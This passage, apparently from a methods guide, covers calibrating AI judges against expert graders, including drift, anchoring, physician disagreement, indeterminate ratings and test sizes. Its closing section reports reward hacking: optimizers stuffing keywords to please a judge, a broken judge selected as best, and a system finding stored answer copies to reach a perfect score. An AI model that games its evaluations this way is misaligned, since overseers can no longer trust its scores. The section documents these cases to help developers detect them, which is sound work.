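The study is good evidence that drift happens but gives little evidence of how often, because its nine participants volunteered through a Twitter post and the researchers did not count how many grades changed. Shankar and colleagues suspect that more time would not settle people's criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs and a new model produces different outputs, but they couldn't test this in a 40-minute session. Exam boards revise their mark schemes after reading real scripts, which suggests that early work on real cases can at least limit drift.

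### When an answer key goes out of date

Suppose a physician grades 50 replies on the medical-care criterion. At first she fails every reply that gives a condition for seeing a doctor without a time limit. Later she sees replies such as "see a doctor if your temperature passes 39°C" and decides that a condition is enough if the user can recognise it. Six of the replies she failed earlier would now pass.

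A judge that follows the expert's current view perfectly will match only 44 of her 50 grades, or 88%. The developer may then try to fix a judge that needs no correction. If the developer uses the 50 grades as examples for the judge, some will contradict others.

Regrading every reply after each change to the rubric would use up the physician's time. It takes less time to store the rubric version with each grade and, when she changes her reading, have her look again only at replies that the judge grades differently under the old and new versions. Adding a few replies that the change should not affect would also show how often she changes a grade for no particular reason. She should regrade both sets without seeing her earlier grades.

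Changing a criterion doesn't always improve it. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the model could do. Asking for a reason helps to distinguish the two. A reason about patients, such as "Users can act on a condition they recognise", would still apply if the developer changed the chatbot, unlike "Most of the replies do it this way".

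### How suggestions change people's answers

Seeing EvalGen's suggested criteria before deciding on their own may have influenced participants, an effect called anchoring. Eight of the nine were pleased that the suggestions matched what they wanted, but six had asked for suggestions before writing criteria or grading anything. We can't tell from the study whether they would have thought of the same criteria unaided.

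Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring in a controlled experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, annotators labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They could apply several of 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus", to each excerpt. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label entered the answer key if at least three applied it.

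One group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text labeled as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted in the form.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured F1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
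| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 is a score that falls both when a model misses labels and when it adds wrong ones. The 0.79 comes from the group that saw plain-text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the answer key had become more like them. F1 also rose for a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.44 to 0.79 when the people writing the answer key had seen its suggestions.

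Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. The suggestions also did not save time, although the groups that saw them had to answer an extra question about how useful they were. Annotators who saw suggestions mostly felt more confident, but they failed simple checks of their understanding about as often as the others.

Anchoring can also change a study's conclusions. The label for people who based vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions, making it the rarest of the personal motivations. With suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common.

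Some of the increase in agreement may have come from the suggestions helping people choose better labels. Twenty labels are hard to keep in mind, and a suggestion can remind someone of one they overlooked. The experiment had no independent set of correct answers, so it can't separate this help from influence. A developer who tests a judge against grades the judge suggested has the same problem, and the test will tend to overstate the judge's accuracy.

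The annotators were crowdworkers. Experts with firm standards of their own may be harder to influence, but Schroeder and colleagues leave that question open. It matters for methods described earlier, such as *APTER* and *MemAlign*, that have people comment on grades the judge has already given. This is a reasonable way to find out why the judge went wrong, but experts should grade held-out cases before they see anything from the judge.

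### Stating a view before the model helps

One protection against anchoring is to have the expert say what matters before the model helps. For the stomach-ache reply, the physician might write "the user needs a sign they can recognise" and fail the reply. She sees that the judge passed it, and why, only after she has done this. If she changes her grade, the developer keeps both grades and her reason for the change. "I missed the second sentence" is a good reason to accept the new grade, while "the judge is probably right" suggests anchoring.

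Because of criteria drift, experts can't list everything that will matter before they have seen any replies. A physician, for example, should write down her reasons for each reply as she grades it and be free to revise them later.

The evidence for working in this order is thin. The two EvalGen participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria found it very useful, and some of the others wished they had too, but nobody measured whether grading first led to better criteria. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows the problem but doesn't test this remedy, because no group gave its own answer before seeing a suggestion. They suggest that showing the model's confidence, or several alternative answers, might also weaken the effect.

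### Disagreements that discussion can settle

Two experts may disagree even if neither has seen the judge's grades. Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *MultEval*, studied how teams deal with this and built a system to help them. They adapted five kinds of disagreement from a theory of how groups reach consensus:

- Meaning: people understand the wording differently.
- Mental model: they expect the criterion to work in different ways.
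- Information: one person knows something that another does not.
- Goals: they want different outcomes.
- Taste: they rank values differently.

Discussion should often settle the first three kinds of disagreement, because someone can supply a definition, an explanation or a fact. If one physician fails a response that says "see a doctor if it gets worse" because she noticed that the patient is a baby, her colleague may agree once she points this out. Differences in goals and taste, such as how to weigh a missed appendicitis against crowded clinics, can remain after the experts have heard each other's reasons.

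It is hard to tell which kind of disagreement lies behind a proposed change. Two of the researchers independently classified 40 changes to criteria for a mental-health chatbot, all written by a language model. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48 for disagreements about meaning and 0.41 for those about goals, but close to zero for the other three kinds. Most of the changes came without a reason, which probably made them harder to classify. A developer would do better to ask the experts why they disagree than to guess from their edits.

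In MultEval, each expert can test a criterion's new wording privately, then submit it as a proposal with examples that show why it is needed. Colleagues can test the proposal, comment, vote or suggest another version, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The system stores the history, so someone who joins later can see why a criterion changed.

Chiang and colleagues tried the system with four teaching experts, who wrote criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. Each expert spent 10 minutes drafting criteria alone, then the group had 30 minutes together. They began by combining their lists and agreeing on vocabulary, and they settled their few disagreements quickly. They dropped one, about how to name the criteria, because they thought it would hardly affect the results.

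This was an easy test because the four had worked together before, shared a professional background, and discussed everything over a video call. One said she would have objected to a criterion that went against her own philosophy of teaching, but none of the criteria did. The study also didn't measure whether the finished criteria improved a judge's grades.

### Who has the final say

Before building MultEval, Chiang and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models, five of them on the same project. In most teams, one person or group had the final say over the criteria, though their role varied from team to team. Domain experts often supplied requirements, and developers or project leaders then chose among them. One interviewee said that the developers had picked the requirements they thought the model could meet, which left out much of the experts'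 experience.

An answer key from such a team may look like the shared view of its experts when it is one person's selection. The four teaching experts were uneasy about giving anyone that power. They first declined to appoint an administrator because they considered themselves equals, then chose one when the work became harder to coordinate. Some expected the administrator to decide which criteria to keep, but the person they chose saw the job as clerical and accepted the proposals without reviewing them. The group still had not agreed on who would settle a serious dispute.

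### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

HealthBench provides a much larger record of expert disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referral, which are close to the stomach-ache example.

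Little of the disagreement among physicians came from some being stricter than others. Which physician was grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in pass and fail grades, and which criterion they were applying explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case and on how a particular physician responded to it. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most extreme physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Correcting for each physician's general strictness would therefore do little to reduce disagreement here.

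Missing information mattered more. For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and what caused it:

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |

Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how often physicians agreed, possibly because they can agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even if nobody knows the right treatment. But if the patient's age is missing, one physician may picture an adult and another a baby, and each may be right about the patient she has in mind.

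This kind of disagreement seems easier to resolve, because the developer can add the missing fact to the test conversation. However, filling every gap would make the test less realistic, since real users leave things out too. The developer can instead decide how the criterion applies when the age is unknown. For example, the rubric could require the reply to ask for it.

We should not expect too much from either fix, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The criterion the physicians were applying explained only 4% to 7%. Clearer criteria could still help, because that figure reflects only differences among existing criteria, which may all be similarly unclear.

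Some of the remaining disagreement may come from inconsistency in each physician's own grading. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies. In cases of atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Having physicians grade the same chatbot responses twice would show how much disagreement remains after accounting for each physician's inconsistency.

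### When more than one grade is defensible

If informed experts still disagree, a case may have no single correct grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate if many of its items have several correct ratings. Most tests of AI judges use forced choice, in which each person must pick one grade. A response set instead records every grade the person considers reasonable.

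Forced choice can favour the wrong judge because people and models may have different habits when two grades seem equally reasonable. Suppose physicians have graded 100 replies. On 60 of them only one grade is defensible, and on the other 40 both a pass and a fail are. When the physicians have to choose, they pass all 40. A developer compares two judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 45 | 60 |
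| Same grade as the physicians on the 40 debatable replies | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement under forced choice | 85% | 70% |
| Defensible grades | 85% | 100% |

The developer picks judge A, which is wrong on a quarter of the clear replies. Judge B never gives an indefensible grade, but the developer rejects it because it tends to fail the debatable replies that the physicians tend to pass.

Forced grades can also hide how many experts would accept the other answer. Suppose six of ten physicians pass a reply and four fail it. If each considers only one grade reasonable, 40% accept a fail. If three of the six who passed it would also have accepted a fail, the figure is 70%. The recorded grades are the same in both cases, but a developer who withholds every reply that at least half of physicians could reasonably fail should release this one in the first case and withhold it in the second. Guerdan and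 colleagues prove that, even if graders make no mistakes, forced grades alone are not enough to recover the response sets (the grades each grader considers reasonable) unless every possible set has its own option.

With a pass-fail criterion, the solution is to add a third option, "either grade is defensible", and to tell graders to use it whenever they think it applies. Tired graders may overuse it to avoid hard decisions, so it helps to ask them for a short reason when they choose it.

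Guerdan and colleagues tested the problem on a public set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data did not separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose one of these would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people about which comments to block 61% of the time, and Mistral Small only 6% of the time. If 30% would have, Claude agreed 55% of the time and Mistral Small 84%. Which model agreed with people more often therefore depended on a share that nobody had measured. Mistral Small's results are what we would expect from a judge that flags almost everything, so its high score does not show that it could tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

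The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected with forced-choice tests performed 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

### How many experts should grade each case

The answer depends on how contested the case is. The table shows how often a majority of randomly chosen graders would match the majority of all physicians, assuming that they grade independently:

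| Physicians who would fail the reply | One grader | Three graders | Five graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% |

On clear cases, a panel of three graders will almost never reach the wrong verdict by chance. When experts are split 60–40, even a panel of five will often reach the minority view, so it makes more sense to record the disagreement than to keep hiring graders until one side wins.

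Using two graders is a common compromise, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases have exactly two. Two graders can reveal a disagreement, but neither side will have a majority. Their agreement is also weak evidence that a case is clear. If physicians in general are evenly split, two of them will still agree half the time, and if the split is 70–30, they will agree 58% of the time. Physicians in general would therefore probably disagree about some of the HealthBench cases where both graders agreed.

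Predicting which cases need more graders would save effort, but Borgohain and Mariathas had little success. Their best model using features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. A developer could instead start with two graders, add more whenever they disagree, and also add more for a random sample of the cases where they agree.

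In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. Decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole population on 30% of items. The simulations assumed that every mix of opinion was equally likely, so their items were probably more contested than those in most real work. One rating per item was about as useful as three if graders had an option for every reasonable answer, so adding an "either" option may be cheaper than adding graders.

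### Four ways to combine experts' grades

Suppose five physicians grade the advice "see a doctor if it gets worse", and three fail it while two pass it. A majority vote records a fail. Majority voting is quick, weights everyone equally and cancels out occasional mistakes, so it suits criteria with a correct answer that a tired grader can miss. But it treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous fail, and it can override the only physician who noticed an important detail, such as that the patient was a baby.

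With adjudication, the physicians discuss the case and try to agree. The two who passed the reply may have assumed that the user was an adult, and may change their grades once someone points out that the conversation doesn't give an age. This takes longer than a vote, but it produces a reason that the developer can add to the rubric and apply to other replies. It works best when the disagreement seems to come from missing information or unclear wording. Because people may defer to the most senior or confident person, each physician should grade alone first. The developer should keep those grades, since a unanimous result after discussion would otherwise hide the original disagreement.

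A developer can also keep the full spread of grades, here 60% fail and 40% pass, and test whether the judge reproduces it. If one judge gives a 60% probability of failing and another gives 100%, only the first has captured the physicians' uncertainty. Keeping the spread is the most faithful record when informed people continue to disagree, and it lets the developer report results on contested cases separately. It requires more than two graders, because two can only produce fail rates of 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone also has to choose the share of fails at which to block a reply, since the chatbot either sends it or does not, and Guerdan and colleagues describe that cutoff as a matter of policy.

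The remaining option is to name one person who decides and answers for the result. A clinical lead could rule that the chatbot should accept more needless appointments to avoid missing serious illness, and write down why. This suits conflicts over goals and values, which more votes or discussion would not settle. It also gives the AI judge one consistent standard to learn. But the standard is only as good as that person's judgement, and it may drift. That person should see each expert's grades and reasons before ruling, and the dissenting grades should stay on file. If the clinic's circumstances change or a patient comes to harm, whoever decides next can see which objections the first person overruled.

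## Whether calibrated judges agree better with experts

Once a developer has decided which experts' grades count, they can test whether calibration has brought the judge's grades closer to those. High agreement after calibration doesn't show this by itself, because the judge may have agreed with the experts equally well before, or may do well only on the cases used to calibrate it.

### What a fair test needs

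A fair test compares one judge before and after calibration, with the same underlying model and settings. If the developer switches to a newer model in between, any gain in agreement with experts may come from the new model. Grades can also vary between runs of an unchanged judge, so each version should grade the cases several times.

Both versions should grade held-out cases, and closely related cases must stay on the same side of the split. Han and Kim kept all summaries of the same article together, since a rule written for one summary may fit the others unusually well. The developer also has to choose the final version before seeing any held-out results, because picking the best of ten versions by their held-out scores makes those cases part of the calibration.

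The experts should grade the held-out cases without seeing the judge's grades. Seeing them could shift the experts' grades toward the judge's, as in Schroeder and colleagues' anchoring experiment.

Agreement between experts shows how much agreement to expect from a judge. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, three pairs of people each labelled 30 responses. The two people in a pair agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and an AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). A gap this small would leave the judge little room to improve. But the human figure comes from only 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the judge could still be several points worse than a person.

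A fair test also needs a control that involves the same effort but no expert input. On SummEval, the judges' agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.516 after Han and Kim's editor model rewrote randomly chosen clauses. If an expert had guided those rewrites, a developer without a control might have credited the expert with the increase. To measure what an expert's answers add, the developer could have a language model answer the same questions in the control and keep everything else the same.

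### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two versions of a judge shows which is better, but not whether the better one can replace an expert. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test for this. It requires at least three people to have graded the same cases, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's grades are about as close to the remaining people's grades as that person's are.

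1. Leave out one expert. For each case, work out what share of the other experts gave the same grade as the judge, and what share gave the same grade as the expert left out. On a numerical scale, use the distance between scores instead.
2. Count the cases on which the judge does at least as well as the expert. Their share of all cases is the judge's advantage probability, ρ(judge). Then count the cases on which the expert does at least as well as the judge, which gives ρ(expert). Ties count for both.
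3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the fact that a judge is cheaper than an expert. The judge wins against this expert if ρ(judge) is significantly higher than ρ(expert) − ε in a paired t-test.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Divide the judge's wins by the number of experts. The judge passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three physicians and a judge grade 100 replies on the medical-care criterion, and the developer sets ε at 0.2:

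| Physician left out | Judge closer to the other two | Physician closer | Tied | ρ(judge) | ρ(physician) | p-value | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.002 | Yes |
| B | 15 | 16 | 69 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.0005 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 16 | 81 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.049 | No |

For physician A, the judge does at least as well on 12 + 72 = 84 replies, and A does at least as well on 16 + 72 = 88. The test statistic divides the gap, less the allowance, by its standard error:

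t = (ρ(physician) − ρ(judge) − ε) / (s / √n)

t = (0.88 − 0.84 − 0.2) / (0.53 / √100) = −3.0

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between A and the judge across replies. A large negative value means the judge is reliably within the allowance. For C, the p-value of 0.049 would be significant on its own, but the correction for three tests requires the largest p-value to be at most about 0.027. The judge therefore wins against two of the three physicians and passes.

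The number 16 appears in every row because, with three physicians giving pass-fail grades, a physician can outscore the judge only when all three agree and the judge differs. When the physicians are split, the judge can side with either group without being penalized. The test therefore penalizes the judge only on clear cases, which suits a criterion that informed people can interpret in more than one way.

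The result depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.1, the same judge would not beat any of the physicians. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to hire. A judge can therefore trail a physician by more than it can trail a crowdworker. That is reasonable if the alternative is having no physician, but for a criterion about emergency care, a developer may want a small allowance regardless of what physicians cost.

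Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt, but results varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on the criteria about colour but did poorly on those about shape, such as whether the border was irregular. Because a judge can replace a person on one criterion and fail on another, the developer should run the test for each criterion.

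The researchers also tested four models as judges on five datasets, with and without four randomly chosen examples in the prompt, each labelled with the majority human grade. With the examples, the judge's average advantage probability rose in 13 of the 20 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. On SummEval it rose for all four models, from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But on a task about emotional support for queer teenagers, GPT-4o's average winning rate dropped from 0.55 to 0.03 with the examples.

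A high advantage probability can also mislead when most cases have the same grade. Without examples, the small model Mistral 7B had the highest advantage probability on SummEval (0.62), although its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.12). GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but an advantage probability of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of scores and offer a version of the test that adjusts for it. Developers should also report an ordinary measure of agreement.

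### Which changes to a rubric help

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) measured how the way a rubric is presented affects two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The human grades came from two existing datasets. One contained school essays on three topics, graded on four or five criteria each. The other contained 250 model responses to written instructions, which experts had checked against a list of yes-or-no questions. The rubrics changed only for the AI judges.

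The table shows Kendall's tau between judge and people. The essay figures are averages over all 13 criteria:

| | All criteria in one request | One request per criterion | Separate requests with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Essays, Llama | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Instructions, GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Instructions, Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

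Asking each question in a separate request made the largest difference on the instruction task. When the judges answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes", perhaps because an early answer influenced the later ones. On essays, separate requests helped Llama but made almost no difference to GPT-4o on average.

Adding context and three graded essays (one good, one average and one poor) significantly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria. For Llama, the same additions significantly improved agreement on two criteria and worsened it on three, which is another reason to retest a rubric when the judge model changes. On the instruction task, the examples had little effect, possibly because they covered different questions from the ones the judge had to answer.

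More graded examples do not always improve agreement. Some of the essay rubrics for a single overall score came with 10 to 18 graded essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on one topic, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. Only the first topic's examples came with explanations of their scores, which may be why the extra examples helped there.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics reduce agreement, but their evidence is mainly a comparison of three essay topics that differ in other ways too. Splitting a complex judgement into parts doesn't reliably help. On the instruction task, GPT-4o agreed better with people when it gave one overall score (0.536) than when the researchers counted how many separate questions each response had passed (0.464). A plain count weights trivial and essential requirements equally. The researchers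 tested only two judges, both several generations old, and they added context and examples together, so we can't tell from this study how much each contributed.

### Six rounds of calibration

Calibration usually takes several rounds, and agreement does not have to rise in each one. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, reports six rounds with a judge that scores the quality of software from 1 to 5. The test set contained 54 code repositories. The number of exact matches follows from the reported percentages:

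| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Share | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for one kind of memory leak | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a second kind of leak | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

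Agreement fell by only one repository in each of rounds 2, 4 and 5. There is no sign that the four rounds of rewriting improved agreement, and the falls are too small to show that rewriting reduced it.

In round 6 the rubric kept its wording, but the judge had to write its reasons before giving a score. Wahi's explanation is that when a judge scores first, it writes reasons to justify the score. The judge gained 9.3 points over round 5, but round 5 was the lowest in the series. It matched expert scores on three more repositories than it had with the original rubric. Even if round 6 had corrected three scores and spoiled none, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in four. The average error was also lower, which makes a real improvement more plausible.

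Other results suggest that asking for reasons first does not always help. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made their judges worse in 45% of cases. Han and Kim tested HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, and found agreement with physicians 0.062 lower than with the original rubric (95% interval 0.035 to 0.088). The prompts also differed in other ways, so putting the explanation first may not have caused the drop.

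The reference scores are a larger problem for Wahi's study. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. A model calibrated to those scores, with an average error of 0.3, labelled the other 39, so for most of the test set the table shows agreement between two models. Wahi acknowledges this.

Wahi also reports that the judge reached 80% agreement on a 15-repository subset used for tuning, but 51.9% on all 54. The subset appears to be part of the 54, in which case the judge matched 12 of those 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting probably explains some of the drop, and the change between human and model labels may explain some too. A developer who checked only the 15 would have expected about twice the agreement the judge reached on new repositories.

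### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) shows roughly how AI judges perform without repeated calibration. The study compared five judges with six clinicians on 524 responses to questions from Rwandan health workers. The judges had a rubric and four examples, but nobody revised the judges' instructions after comparing their grades with the clinicians'.

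The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded too leniently and GPT-5 too harshly. Judges combined so that such biases could offset each other matched the clinicians on only one more criterion. The judges also missed demographic bias that the clinicians saw in the responses.

Correcting the scores might have offset the leniency and harshness, but not the missed bias. Catching that bias would require clinicians to explain what they saw, ideally with examples from Rwanda.

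The experts' time is the main cost. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, an earlier study in Rwanda, paid six senior doctors about $9.17 for each response they graded, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. These add up to 524, so the later study probably reused their grades. At that rate, one set of grades costs about $4,800. By comparison, Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 requests to AI judges, or about a fifth of a cent each.

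Judges have done much better on some medical tasks. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians (kappa 0.852) on chatbot answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge used the same four-category framework as the physicians. This clearer task may explain why agreement was higher than in Rwanda, but the setting, language and measure of agreement also differed.

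### The studies side by side

The table includes GradeHITL, in which an expert answers a judge's questions, and Databricks' test of MemAlign on data-science notebooks. For GradeHITL, the "before" result comes from GPT-4o using the experts' original rubric. Higher numbers are better except for MemAlign, where the figures are average errors.

| Study and measure | Expert input | Held-out test | Before | After | Control |
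|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradeHITL (Li and colleagues), kappa | Graded answers and replies to questions | Yes | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.60, graded answers only |
| MemAlign, model training | Scores with reasons | Yes | 0.68 | 0.18 | None |
| MemAlign, data exploration | Scores with reasons | Yes | 0.41 | about 0.54 | None |
| Han and Kim, SummEval, tau | None | Yes | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516, random clauses |
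| Huynh and colleagues, essays, GPT-4o, tau | Three graded essays per topic | Yes | 0.552 | 0.604 | None |
| Huynh and colleagues, essays, Llama, tau | Three graded essays per topic | Yes | 0.603 | 0.598 | None |
| Wahi, exact matches | Scores for 15 of 54 repositories | Partly | 46.3% | 51.9% | None |
| Williams and colleagues, criteria matched | Rubric and four examples | No calibration to test | Not measured | 4 of 11 | None |

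The clearest gains come from systems that learned from human grades on the same kind of work. In GradeHITL, a control that had the graded answers but no replies from an expert showed more than three-quarters of the rise in kappa. The replies account for at most the remaining 0.07. Han and Kim's judges received no human grades, and their agreement with people did not improve.

The rows don't show which method is best, because the tasks, measures and starting points all differ. GradeHITL and MemAlign had more room to improve than a judge that already agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. Most of the studies with experts had no control. Han and Kim's study had the strictest control but involved no experts.

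### How many cases a test needs

Many of these tests are too small to detect a modest improvement. Suppose a judge matches the experts on 80% of replies and calibration raises this to 83%. Both versions grade the same replies, so only the replies whose grade changes affect the gain. If 10% of grades change, calibration must correct 6.5% of all grades and make 3.5% wrong for a net gain of 3 points.

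The number of cases needed is approximately:

n = 7.85 × share of grades that change / gain²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a gain of 0.03:

| Grades that change | Corrected | Spoiled | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% | about 440 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | about 870 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | about 1,740 |

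If each version of the judge graded different replies, the test would need about 2,600 replies per version, or 5,200 in total. Having both versions grade the same replies is an easy way to reduce that number. Ten criteria applied to one reply do not count as ten separate cases, because one misreading of the reply may cause errors on several criteria.

If 10% of grades change, a test on GradeHITL's roughly 275 answers can reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more, twice the 2.5 points GradeHITL gained over GradeOpt. A test on Wahi's 54 repositories can detect only gains of about 12 points or more. Tests this small can easily miss a real improvement, and statistically significant results from them tend to exaggerate the gain.

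Experts' mistakes further increase the number of cases needed. If 10% of the pass-fail grades in the answer key are wrong at random, some grades that calibration corrected will look wrong. A true gain of 3 points then shows up as 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 2.4 points, and the test needs about 1,360 cases instead of 870.

At the Rwandan rate, one physician's grades for 870 replies would cost about $8,000, and three physicians' grades about $24,000. A developer who can't afford that can still test for a large gain, but a small one will remain uncertain. The developer could also run both versions of the judge on thousands of ungraded replies and pay experts to grade only a random sample of those on which the versions differ. If the grades are pass or fail, exactly one version will match the expert on each of these replies. This method costs much less and shows which version is better, but not how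 well either agrees with experts overall.

### New subjects and new models

An agreement figure applies to the kind of work tested. A judge calibrated on stomach aches may misjudge which symptoms are urgent in pregnancy. The figure may not hold for another criterion, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, or for another language. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, the preprint of the Rwandan study, reports that the judges' performance and cost-effectiveness fell in Kinyarwanda.

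Agreement can also fall when the developer replaces the chatbot but keeps the same judge. Suppose the judge agrees with experts on 98% of ordinary replies but only 50% of those that give a vague condition, such as "see a doctor if it gets worse". If 10% of the old chatbot's replies give vague conditions, overall agreement is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 93%. If 40% of the new chatbot's replies do, agreement drops to 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 50% ≈ 79%.

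In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues had several models decide whether answers to French medical questions meant the same as a reference answer, and found that the models' judgements depended on which model had written the answer. Using a judge to compare an old chatbot with a new one is therefore risky if experts have checked the judge only on the old one's replies. A small sample of expert grades for each new model would show whether the judge still agrees with experts as well as it did before.

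### Outputs optimized to please the judge

The problem is worse when a developer uses the judge's grades to improve the chatbot, because the chatbot can learn the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge has been calibrated with physicians to accept a temperature above 39°C as a condition the user can recognise. A chatbot trained on its grades might add "see a doctor if your temperature passes 39°C" to every reply, even one about a sprained ankle. The judge would pass these replies even though a physician would not. Earlier test cases would not have revealed the problem, because no chatbot had yet written such replies.

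Wahi describes several real cases, including a system for checking contracts in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to get better grades from a judge. The judge gave better grades to explanations with certain keywords, so the rewritten instructions put those words into every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding faults in contracts.

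The same thing can happen while a developer calibrates the judge itself. In an early version of Wahi's code-quality system, an automatic revision deleted the judge's entire rubric. The judge's answers became unreadable, and the software recorded a score of 3 for each. Because human scores tended to be near the middle of the scale, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the broken judge as the best version, and the problem went unnoticed until a person read the result.

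Wahi recommends automatic checks that the judge cannot overrule, such as rejecting any revision that changes the answer's required format. Another safeguard is to plant a few cases that a system could pass only by cheating. In one test, a system scored 47 out of 47, even though one case had a nonsensical answer that nobody could have reached by reading the contract. The perfect score showed that the system had found stored copies of the answers. Without access to them, it scored 68.1%.

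Held-out cases protect less against a system learning to satisfy its judge than against overfitting. On a set of 100 contract cases, Wahi's optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for revision and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on the 19 held out. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence of real improvement, but an AI judge graded both groups, and a trick that raises the judge's grades would work equally well on new cases. To check whether the improvement is real, experts have to grade a fresh sample of outputs produced after the optimization, without seeing the judge's grades. If the judge's pass rate has risen and the experts' has not, the system has learned to satisfy the judge.

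## What written criteria and explanations reveal about a grade

Agreement figures show how often a judge gives the same grade as the experts, but not why it gave that grade. To find out why, a developer can look at the judge's rules and at the explanations it writes. Three questions then need separate answers:

- Can an expert read and dispute the rules the judge received?
- Does the judge's explanation match its verdict?
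- Did the reason in the explanation produce the grade?

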